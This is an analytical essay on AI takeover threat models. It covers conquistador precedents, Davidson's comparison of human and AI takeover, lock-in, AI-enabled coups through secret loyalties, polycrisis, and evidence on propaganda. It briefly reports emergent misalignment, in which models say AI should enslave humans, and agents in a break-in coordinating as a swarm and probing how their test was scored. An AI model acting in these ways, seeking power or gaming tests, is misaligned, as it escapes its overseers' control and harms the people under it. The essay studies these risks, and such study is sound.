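Farrell and Shalizi are right that language models get most of their abilities from human writing, but something made from human records can still act. A firm's procedures are largely documents, and the firm can follow them to buy a factory or sue a rival. Farrell and colleagues also accept that an artificial system could in principle become an intelligent agent, though they treat how to deal with one as a separate debate. Their argument supports studying what AI does inside institutions now, but it gives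 little reason to dismiss the risk of takeover by later systems.

### A few hundred soldiers against an empire

Supporters of the takeover argument often cite conquests to show that a small group can defeat a much larger one. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés entered the city as a visitor, took the emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. When a Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlán then drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them, but Cortés came back with a larger army and captured the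 city in 1521.

Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. He promised the emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and then gave orders to the Incas through him. In the Indian Ocean, Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

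Kokotajlo doubts that better weapons fully explain these victories. He asks us to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. They would have known the country much better than he did, but they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century.

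Kokotajlo concludes from this that an AI system wouldn't need miraculous technology to take over. Moderately better software for drones, hacking and propaganda might be enough. But no AI system has the conquistadors' experience of conquest. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, which is possible but can't be inferred from the conquistadors' success. Their opponents had also never faced such an invasion, whereas people have been discussing AI takeover for decades.

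### Disease, allies and time

Some readers objected that the conquerors had won these wars because of disease. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lesson might hold only in times of "chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three history books. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of a plague or a civil war.

Disease and disorder may have mattered much more for conquering whole empires than for holding a few harbours, which was all Afonso de Albuquerque wanted. Cortés had already taken the Aztec emperor hostage when smallpox reached the capital, so disease doesn't explain his early success. But it killed the next emperor and many of the city's defenders before the final siege. An epidemic probably also killed the Inca ruler whose death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In tropical Africa, where disease killed Europeans instead, the Portuguese had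 the same kinds of ships and guns but controlled little of the interior for centuries.

Local allies mattered at least as much. At the final siege of Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors. Some historians describe the fall of the city as a revolt by the Aztecs' enemies and subjects, which the Spaniards joined. The Spaniards still ended up in charge, and they broke their treaties with their allies.

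Kokotajlo therefore suggests imagining a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end its advisers have become the real rulers. This scenario is more plausible than machines fighting alone, and it partly answers Grace's point that AI systems may lack allies. It also gives people more chances to prevent a takeover, because allies can change their minds. Some of Cortés's allies did abandon him, but too few to save the city. Kokotajlo admits that he can't fully explain why no local ruler managed to exploit the quarrels among the Spaniards.

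Mexico's capital fell in a little over two years, but other conquests took much longer. In Peru, the Spaniards' puppet emperor, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. Resistance there lasted until 1572, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. People could still fight back after their ruler was captured, though most of their attempts failed.

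The conquistadors also differed from AI, in some ways that favour humans and others that favour AI. The Aztecs couldn't attack Spain, whereas people can shut down data centres. But an AI system could make copies of itself, which Cortés couldn't do with his soldiers. The Spaniards also had a reason to keep the conquered alive, because they wanted people to work for them, and an AI system might not share that reason.

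### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expects to be accused of picking only convenient cases. He replies that three huge conquests by people from one small region, in one short period, can't be a coincidence. He also guessed that there would be a third such case when he had only Cortés and Pizarro in mind, and then found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. He doesn't think the conquistadors had many failures to offset these successes.

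But there were quite a few, including one by Afonso himself:

| Expedition | Result |
|---|---|
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Aden, 1513 | The assault failed, and Portugal never fully closed the Red Sea trade route |
| Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | Maya warriors killed about half of his men, and he died of his wounds |
| Juan Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | Local warriors drove off the colonists, and he died of his wounds |
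| Portuguese fleets, southern China, 1521–22 | Chinese fleets defeated them twice |
| Pánfilo de Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 men marched inland, and four eventually reached Mexico City |
| Hernando de Soto, North America, 1539–43 | He and about half of his 600 men died without conquering anything |

Narváez was the commander who had gone to Mexico to arrest Cortés. His men had similar weapons to Cortés's men and came from the same country, so the difference in results must be due to something else, such as luck, leadership or the lack of a single ruler to capture.

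Kokotajlo's prediction was a reasonable test of whether Cortés and Pizarro were unique, but it couldn't show how often such expeditions succeeded. He could have found Afonso's victories even if a hundred other commanders had failed. Ten successes would be a 50% success rate if there were twenty expeditions but 1% if there were a thousand, and a list of the successes doesn't include the total number of expeditions.

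Other writers have added conquests to the list, such as the Norman conquest of England and the Manchu conquest of China, but these succeeded too. The Norwegian king Harald Hardrada also invaded England in the autumn of 1066, but he died in battle at Stamford Bridge less than three weeks before William of Normandy won at Hastings.

Counting every failed invasion would still not give a probability of AI takeover, because people disagree about which cases are similar enough to count. Grace points out that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them. She also cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Japan is another counterexample, because it kept its independence after American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, and it built a modern army and navy within a few decades. Arbital calls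 it “reference class tennis” when each side answers the other's example with one of its own.

Cortés's conquest of Mexico shows that a small force can bring down a society thousands of times its size, although he needed smallpox and a great many allies to do it. Kokotajlo concludes only that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think. We can't judge how probable it is from sixteenth-century wars, because that depends on things such as how often AI systems would try to gain power and whether people would notice in time.

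## Takeover by AI compared with takeover by people using AI

If advanced AI makes it possible to seize control of the world, either the AI systems or the people directing them might do it. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, takes both dangers seriously but leans towards the view that people would be the worse rulers. Discussions of takeover often assume the opposite. He presents the essay as a rough research note and isn't very confident in its conclusions.

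### Why a human ruler might be worse

Davidson first compares how people and AI systems get their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from bad behaviour because nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all the time. Developers choose what to reward in an AI system and can monitor it closely. They trained the chatbots of early 2025 to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Davidson found them kinder and more patient than most people.

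Davidson also expects many people who seize power to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, a readiness to manipulate others, and a lack of empathy). Such a ruler might torture people for revenge or pleasure. An AI system with strange goals would probably have no interest in anyone's pain, although it might kill people who were in its way. He expects that an AI clever enough to take over would avoid disastrous blunders, such as mishandling a threat of war, though a human ruler who listened to AI advisers might avoid them too.

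Some considerations suggest that takeover by a person would be less bad than takeover by an AI. Most people value friendship, love and games, and a ruler who was already rich and secure would have less reason to mistreat anyone. The historical evidence for the second point is weak. Stalin, for example, had already defeated his main rivals when he began the terror of 1937–38, though he may not have felt secure.

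The comparison also depends on how much weight we give to the long-term future. Davidson asks how well each ruler would use the resources that humanity could eventually reach, including those beyond Earth. By that measure, an AI that killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation could be better than a dictator who let people live but used those resources badly. Someone who cares mainly about the eight billion people alive now might prefer the dictator, because even a cruel dictator usually wants people to rule over and so would keep many of them alive.

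### A takeover as evidence of bad values

Davidson's main argument against his own view is that we should compare a person who would seize power with an AI system that would seize power, rather than an average person with an average AI system. Developers will try to prevent takeover, so if an AI system attempts one, its training probably went badly wrong. Davidson illustrates this with a graph, and invented numbers can show how it works.

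Suppose we could score everyone's values on a single scale, where higher is better. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. AI scores have a higher mean of 1 but a wider spread of 2, because we know less about what future systems will value. Only those who score below −1 seize power. For a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the average score below a cut-off c is:

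μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (c − μ) / σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve to the left of z. The cut-off is one spread below the mean for both groups, so z is −1 and φ(z)/Φ(z) is about 1.525. The humans who seize power average 0 − 1.525, or about −1.5, and the AIs that do average 1 − 2 × 1.525, or about −2.1. About 16% of each group would seize power, but the AIs that did would be worse rulers on average than the humans, even though AIs as a group have better values on average.

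The result depends heavily on the spread of AI values. With a spread of 1, AI seizers would average −1.4, slightly better than human seizers, and only about 2% of AI systems would seize power. Above a spread of about 1.25, AI seizers would average worse than human ones.

Davidson has some reasons to think that the range of possible AI values is narrower than people fear. He doubts that AI systems will care about things that seem completely alien to us, because they appear to learn many of the same concepts as people. He also thinks the distribution of human values could have a long tail of very cruel people.

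The human spread reflects real differences between people, while much of the AI spread reflects our ignorance about systems nobody has built yet. Better ways of examining an AI system's goals could reduce that ignorance, though they might reveal that its values are bad.

### Values and willingness to cooperate

Davidson then amends the argument by adding that whether someone seizes power may depend less on what they ultimately want than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. A person who wanted to end poverty might stage a coup, while a selfish person might never consider one. An AI takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to make the system corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction or shutdown, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good aims.

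We can extend the example by giving everyone a separate score for cooperation and letting the least cooperative 16% of each group seize power. The result then depends on the correlation, r, between cooperation and good values. The humans who seize power have an average values score of −1.525r, and the AIs who do have an average of 1 − 3.05r.

| Correlation between cooperation and good values | Average values of human seizers | Average values of AI seizers |
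|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 0.66 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |

AI is the better ruler if the correlation is below about 0.66. The correlation could also differ between humans and AI. It might be 0.8 for humans, because contempt for rules and indifference to suffering often go together in people with dark triad traits, and 0.5 for AI. Humans who seize power would then average −1.2, and AIs that seize power would average −0.5.

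The amendment makes Davidson's view much more plausible, but it needs evidence that an AI system can keep good aims when its training in cooperation fails.

### Evidence on AI conduct since early 2025

Later evidence suggests that an AI system's good qualities can fail together. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and it sometimes produced statements that AI should enslave humans. This counts against Davidson's amendment, because training in one kind of bad behaviour appeared to damage the model's other values. It also weakens his claim that AI would be less likely to be cruel, since a model trained on human writing can imitate human cruelty.

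However, the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learnt something about the intention behind the code, so developers may be able to prevent some of these failures by explaining why a task is legitimate.

In the break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of agents that were supposed to work independently found ways to communicate and acted as a swarm. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint in 2026, calls this a disturbing preview. METR, which tests AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. That looks more like excessive determination to do well on a task than like sadism or revenge.

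Davidson had worried about this kind of determination. He expected future systems to do much of their training on tasks that a program could grade automatically, such as writing software. This would reward them more for using resources well and finishing on time than for being kind. A system with only those drives might fill the future with activity that has no value to anyone. He suggested training coding AIs in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and where developers would sometimes check how they behaved.

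The newer evidence therefore weakens the premise that AI systems will stay as decent as the chatbots of early 2025 appeared to be. But it does little to show that AI systems would be worse than the people most likely to seize power, because no one has tested would-be dictators and AI systems in comparable situations.

A coup could also end in AI takeover, because the plotters would have to hand a lot of power to AI systems while hiding the plan from anyone who might check those systems. If the plotters stayed in charge, that would be some evidence that the AI was obedient.

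### What ended earlier tyrannies

The harm a takeover does also depends on how long it lasts. Past tyrannies have ended, or become much less deadly, when the ruler died, soldiers or officials refused orders, the population revolted, or another state intervened. AI could weaken all of these checks, though not equally.

The Soviet Union and China both became less repressive after Stalin and Mao died. In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter on totalitarianism, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession is the key to whether such a regime lasts. But regimes usually survive a ruler's death. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases.

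*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could solve the succession problem. A ruler could have an AI system learn their values in detail and store exact copies of it in many places. AI officials could later consult the copies about new situations, and the regime could regularly compare the copies and repair any that had changed. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if no one else was strong enough to threaten it.

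Digital copying is very reliable if errors are independent. Suppose nine computers each have a 1% chance of corrupting their copy in a given year, and an annual check restores all nine to the majority version. A majority of the copies would be corrupted in the same year about once in 80 million years. But an attacker who broke into all nine, or a flaw present from the start, would defeat the check.

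Most dictators have also had to keep other powerful people on their side. Caplan notes in his lectures that a dictator who ignores these people risks a coup, though he thinks Stalin's Soviet Union and the Kims' North Korea came close to rule by one person. Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would remove this dependence. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes two other routes to a coup. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or government later adopts. A small group could also keep AI systems for itself that were much better at strategy or hacking than anyone else's.

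According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the permanent loyalty of AI supporters would be much easier to ensure than that of human ones. But a government would first have to give AI systems control of enough weapons and offices, which would take time and might alarm people. The government could also require military AI to refuse illegal orders, have independent experts look for secret loyalties, and buy systems from several developers. AI would weaken the check that human supporters place on leaders only if people failed to take these precautions or the precautions didn't work.

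Revolts tend to succeed when soldiers refuse to shoot, so replacing soldiers with AI would make revolts less effective. This would add to the effects of the weaker strikes and closer surveillance that Kulveit and colleagues expect. Such surveillance doesn't require a dictatorship or very advanced technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that the features of AI systems that enable authoritarian practices appear under many kinds of government and don't depend on highly accurate AI.

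Foreign rivals are the hardest check to remove, because they could use AI as well. Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian states with rivals. They must let future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind, but contact with freer countries may make those leaders lose faith in the regime. AI might ease this dilemma by letting the state do research without sending anyone abroad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI might also let a country commit itself irrevocably to retaliating with weapons of mass destruction, which would discourage invasion. A regime would be safer still if it got so far ahead that it had no serious rivals, or if it controlled a world government.

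Caplan's estimates depend heavily on how many independent countries there are. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. In the chapter, he lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one remains. He admits these are guesses, and he made them long before modern AI.

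An AI takeover would start without some of the checks that a human dictator has to remove. AI rulers wouldn't age, and they wouldn't need human soldiers once they could maintain their own equipment. The remaining threats to their rule would be rival AI systems, technical failures, and people who had kept enough power to fight back. A human dictator might relent or have a milder successor, so an AI takeover seems somewhat more likely to be permanent, unless the dictator deliberately uses AI to prevent any later change.

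### Reasons to doubt permanence

Removing most threats to a regime is not enough to make it permanent. Suppose a regime faces four independent threats, each with a 1% chance of ending it in any year. It has about a 2% chance of surviving for a century. If AI removes three of the threats, that chance rises to 37%, but the chance of surviving for a thousand years is still only about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, the regime would need to cut its total annual risk to about 0.07%. These figures assume that the annual risk stays constant, though it might fall as the regime became more secure.

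Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, treats lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes), he calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no detailed technical report supports it. The later paper by Finnveden and colleagues partly fills this gap by making a good case that lock-in is technically possible, but that doesn't establish how likely a real ruler would be to achieve it.

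80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that such an outcome isn't particularly likely. The regime would have to solve serious technical problems while its own citizens and the rest of the world resisted, and before it had the complete control that would make those problems easier.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A police state can frighten people into obedience, but it can't threaten an AI agent or extract a confession from it. Agents can cross borders, break the law and undermine the government. Automation may also leave many citizens unemployed and angry.

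This argument gives a dictator good reason not to expect perfect obedience from AI. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because AI systems that escaped the dictator's control might not obey other people either. It also partly conflicts with the claim that AI supporters would be permanently loyal, since both can't be true of the same systems. Which one is right depends on how well developers solve the problem of controlling AI.

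### The danger of power itself

Some writers are less concerned with whether people or machines take over than with how much power advanced AI would give to whoever controls it. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that superhuman AI could lead to a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology capable of killing most or all of humanity. He thinks the usual focus on rogue AI is a mistake, partly because people who find that scenario implausible then dismiss the whole danger.

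His main example is an engineered virus. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s and made chemical weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than it had hoped. A similar group with superhuman scientific advice might be much more competent. Developers can train an AI system to refuse to give such advice, but others can copy the methods and build one that doesn't refuse.

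Nielsen therefore thinks that work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, could increase the overall danger. Training with human ratings made ChatGPT polite enough to become a popular product, and its success helped start a race to build more powerful systems. And although a system that reliably obeys its owner is less likely to take over for itself, it is more useful to an owner who wants to take over.

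Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will adapt, for example by controlling the equipment that makes viruses and by using AI for defence. He expects this to work for a while, as it has for thousands of earlier technologies. But governments were very slow to deal with leaded petrol and asbestos, and they might have much less time to deal with a new virus. Nielsen doesn't estimate the probability that a recipe for ruin exists. His argument that powerful knowledge is dangerous is persuasive, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether misuse is more likely than AI takeover.

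In Mint, Basu accepts that AI agents might turn against their creators, but he thinks a "more realistic scenario" is that a few extremely rich people use AI to set up a global dictatorship modelled on North Korea. He proposes a special tax on their wealth, with the money going to people on low incomes. The tax might reduce the power of technology billionaires, but it wouldn't do much to restrain a president who already commanded an army of AI systems. Basu doesn't explain in detail why takeover by people is more realistic than takeover by AI.

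Nielsen worries that if everyone has access to dangerous AI, one cult might be able to kill millions, while Basu worries that a few people with sole access might be able to rule everyone else. Basu points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war, the United States, did so when no other country had them. Nielsen thinks that fewer than ten nuclear powers may be able to avoid using the bomb but that thousands of rogue groups could not. Both could be right if the safest arrangement is a small number of powerful actors who can restrain one another.

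A world authority strong enough to keep dangerous technology away from everyone could become a dictatorship. In the chapter that Econlib quotes, Caplan warned that exaggerated fear of global disasters could become the excuse for a world government, which might be the greater threat. But countries can agree to inspect laboratories or data centres and still keep their own armies, as they have under nuclear weapons treaties.

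### Several harms at once

Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't begin with anyone seizing power. Bales assumes that many governments and companies still share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system has limitless ambitions. His model could therefore apply even if sceptics are right to reject some of the main premises of the takeover argument.

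In this model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment. These harms will interact and do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The combined damage could then cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Two events can interact to cause harm that neither would cause alone. Suppose a health service can treat 1,000 emergency patients a day and usually receives 500. If a cyberattack halves its capacity, it can still just treat everyone, and the same is true if an outbreak doubles the number of patients. If both happen at once, 500 patients a day go without treatment.

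Bales thinks AI could similarly weaken a whole society's ability to respond. Inequality could cause unrest, and repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Rich people might be slow to act because they could pay for private hospitals and live in gated communities. Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what was wrong.

From there, Bales sees three routes to permanent disaster. A small number of people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. People could also lose control gradually, as competition forced them to hand more decisions to AI. Or an AI system could take over a society that was already too weak and divided to resist. This system could be less capable than one that had to defeat a well-organised society, and a weaker tendency to seek power might be enough to make it try.

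This partly answers the objection that a takeover would need an implausibly powerful AI. But each step adds uncertainty, and Bales claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to study. He chooses to focus on what might go wrong, and leaves aside the possibility that AI will help defence more than attack. Interactions can also reduce harm, and he gives the example of a dramatic AI accident that leads governments to regulate AI carefully before something worse happens.

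## Field evidence on propaganda, advertising and nudging

Many of the ways AI might harm people, including the disinformation in Bales's scenario, depend on changing what large numbers of people believe or do. Governments and firms have long tried to do this, but it is hard to tell how well they have succeeded, because people choose what they read and listen to. If listeners to a racist radio station are more violent than other people, the station may have made them more violent, or people who were already violent may have been more likely to listen.

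Hilly country can provide a natural experiment on the effects of broadcasting calls for murder, which nobody would do to randomly chosen villages. FM radio needs a fairly clear path between transmitter and receiver, so one village may get a good signal while a similar village behind the next hill gets none.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. The country's most popular radio station, RTLM, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how many people took part in the violence because of the station.

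The radio station RTLM had one transmitter on a high mountain and another in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used terrain maps to predict how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive the signal. He then compared villages in the same district, allowing for their altitude and distance from a transmitter. The station's founders may have put the transmitters where they expected support, but they could hardly have chosen which villages had their signal blocked by hills. He measured violence by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted. Nationwide, there were about 77,000 cases of organised violence, mostly by militias, and 433,000 of violence by ordinary civilians.

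Full reception raised the number of people prosecuted by 62–69% compared with no reception. Few villages had full reception, so the effect on the whole country was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the station. He also attributes 29% of militia violence to it, and most of that effect came from villages influencing their neighbours. Militia members who heard the broadcasts may have gone to nearby villages to recruit, or the message may have spread by word of mouth.

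Reception of Radio Rwanda, the government station, which was less extreme than RTLM, had no detectable effect on violence. RTLM had much less effect where more people had been to primary school, perhaps because people who could read had access to newspapers with other views. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, but only by assuming that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

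Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, disputes the common belief that radio drove the genocide. He drew on a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and no one named it as the most important reason. Most said an official or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Most of the killing also took place in April, before the most extreme broadcasts on record, which date from mid-May onwards.

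These findings conflict less than they seem to. The 15% who said that radio led them to take part are a larger share than Yanagizawa-Drott's 10%. A man whose recruiter had listened to RTLM could also truthfully say that the station had never influenced him directly. And as Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out, an estimate of the station's effect can't disprove Straus's main argument that the broadcasts mattered only because of the violence already going on around them.

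In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018), who worked for an American free-speech organisation, objects more directly that reception in a village is a poor measure of who listened. Farmers probably took radios to their fields on the hillsides, where the signal was better, and people without a radio listened in bars or at a neighbour's house. Danning also tested Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model on villages it had not been fitted to. Given two villages at random, the model picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time with the data on radio reception and 64.5% of the time without it.

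The point about listening is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 51,000, although random errors in measuring who listened would usually make the effect look smaller than it was. The ranking test is weaker evidence because villages differed greatly in violence for many other reasons, and a modest but real effect of radio might hardly improve the ranking. On balance, RTLM probably made the genocide worse without being its main cause.

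### Radio against the Nazis and for them

Until 1929, German radio stations mostly avoided politics. The elected government then introduced political news that favoured its own side, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) compared election results in places with stronger and weaker signals before and after these changes.

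| Election | Who controlled political broadcasting | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | The elected government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | The Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio reduced the Nazis' vote share by about four percentage points in 1930. In 1933, after only five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, radio increased it by about three points. This is good evidence that the effect of a medium depends on who controls it.

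It is much weaker evidence for the boast by Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels that the party could not have taken power without radio. The Nazi share of the vote had already grown from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, while the party was shut out of broadcasting. The March 1933 election was not fully free, since the Nazis had arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings.

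Once the dictatorship was in place, antisemitic broadcasts led to more deportations of Jews, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them, and to more antisemitic letters in a Nazi newspaper. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–50. Where antisemitism had historically been low, the broadcasts reduced both denunciations and antisemitic letters.

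Adena and colleagues take this backfiring as a sign that the broadcasts changed some people's minds, for or against the regime. If the only effect of the broadcasts had been to let antisemites know they could act without punishment, the broadcasts should not have reduced hostility anywhere.

Radio can inform people without changing their attitudes. *Local Radio on Tanzanian Public Opinion* (Green, Groves and colleagues, 2023) compared villages inside and outside the range of a local station. People in villages with a signal knew significantly more about national politics and were more interested in it, but their views on gender issues changed only sporadically.

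### Election campaigns that changed almost no votes

American election campaigns seem to persuade even fewer people. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on contact such as home visits, phone calls and post. The average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own and again found an average effect of zero. According to Mother Jones, contact a few months before an election could appear to work, but the effect had worn off by election day.

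One important exception was Working America, a group linked to the trade unions. Early in the campaign, it ran experiments to find out which kinds of voters its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on those voters. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition.

Their evidence is strongest for personal contact and weaker for television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising won votes in elections from 2000 to 2018, but far fewer in presidential races than in races for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates.

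The American and German results can both be right, because they measure different things. A canvasser who visits an American voter in October adds one conversation to months of news and advertising from both sides, and the voter probably already has a preferred party. Adena and colleagues measured the effect of a whole medium carrying only one side, and even that was only three or four percentage points.

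RTLM also had a kind of power over its listeners that American canvassers don't have over voters. Besides arguing, it told Hutus that they could kill Tutsis and take their property without punishment, and that anyone who refused might be treated as an enemy. The threat was real, since militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A listener could therefore decide to join an attack without hating Tutsis any more than before.

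### Advertisers and the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt

In most commercial advertising, as in American elections, rivals advertise too. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman (2021) studied 288 consumer brands using another natural experiment: neighbouring counties in the United States can receive different advertisements because they belong to different television markets. For the median brand, doubling its advertising would have raised sales by only about 1%. These were mostly familiar products, and we can learn little from the result about campaigns that hide a product's dangers, such as Purdue's marketing of OxyContin.

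The tobacco industry's campaign is the best-documented case of companies misleading the public. Tobacco executives met in New York in 1953 and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they claimed there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promised to pay for research into the question.

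Millions of pages of tobacco companies' files, made public by whistleblowers and lawsuits in the 1990s, show what the companies were thinking. A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo includes the line “Doubt is our product”. In 1972 Fred Panzer, of the industry's lobbying group, described the industry's strategy as “creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it”. He believed this had helped the industry win important battles. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

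The tobacco companies' files are excellent evidence of what the companies intended, but much poorer evidence of how many people they fooled. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from 41% in 1954 to only about 50% in 1960. It reached 71% in 1969, after the government had issued an official report and put warnings on packets. The slow rise before 1960 is what we would expect if the companies' campaign worked. But many smokers were addicted and had their own reasons to doubt that smoking caused cancer, and there was no similar country without the campaign to compare with the United States.

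Panzer's strategy might have worked better than ordinary advertising because the companies only had to give people who already wanted to smoke a reason to wait for more research, rather than convince them that cigarettes were safe. Given tobacco's death toll, a campaign that delayed action by even a few years could have caused a great many deaths, though no one can say how many.

### Facebook and the Rohingya

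In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Facebook was by then the main source of news for many people in Myanmar, and some hardly used any other part of the internet. The New York Times reported in 2018 that as many as 700 soldiers had worked on a secret propaganda operation on Facebook. They set up pages about pop stars and other popular subjects, attracted large audiences, and then used them to spread false and hateful stories about Muslims.

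Facebook was badly prepared for this. Reuters found that in early 2015 the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. United Nations investigators called its response slow and ineffective. Facebook did not ban the head of the army until August 2018, a year after the attacks began, and in November 2018 it admitted it had not done enough. Amnesty International (2022) goes further, arguing that Facebook's algorithms actively promoted hateful posts because they kept people on the site.

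It is well established that Myanmar's army used Facebook to spread hatred and that the company failed to stop it, but much less clear how much of the violence would have happened anyway. Soldiers carried out most of the attacks under orders, and the army had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and in the early 1990s, long before Facebook existed. Nobody has found a natural experiment in Myanmar like the one in Rwanda, where hills blocked radio reception in some villages.

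The causal evidence from Germany is better. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) found that when hostility to refugees rose on Facebook, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used the site. This link weakened during Facebook and local internet outages. The German results make it more plausible that Facebook contributed to the violence in Myanmar, but the two countries are too different to use the German estimates to measure that contribution.

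This case is hard to assign to either states or firms, because the army wrote the propaganda and a company that did not want anyone killed supplied the audience.

### Nudges in journals and in government

Nudging is a much milder form of influence, and researchers have tested it far more thoroughly. Since 2010, many governments have set up "nudge units" to test small changes, such as rewording a letter reminding people to pay a bill. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared nudges in academic papers with 126 trials, including unpublished ones, that two large American nudge units ran on 23 million people.

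| | Academic papers | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| People who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase from the nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to publication bias, which arises when journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Small studies make this bias worse. Suppose a nudge raises the share of people who act by 1.4 points, from 26% to 27.4%, and many researchers test it with 400 people in each group. Chance alone will often move a trial's result by three points or more, and an increase has to be at least about six points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant increases, the average published increase will be more than seven points, about five times the true effect.

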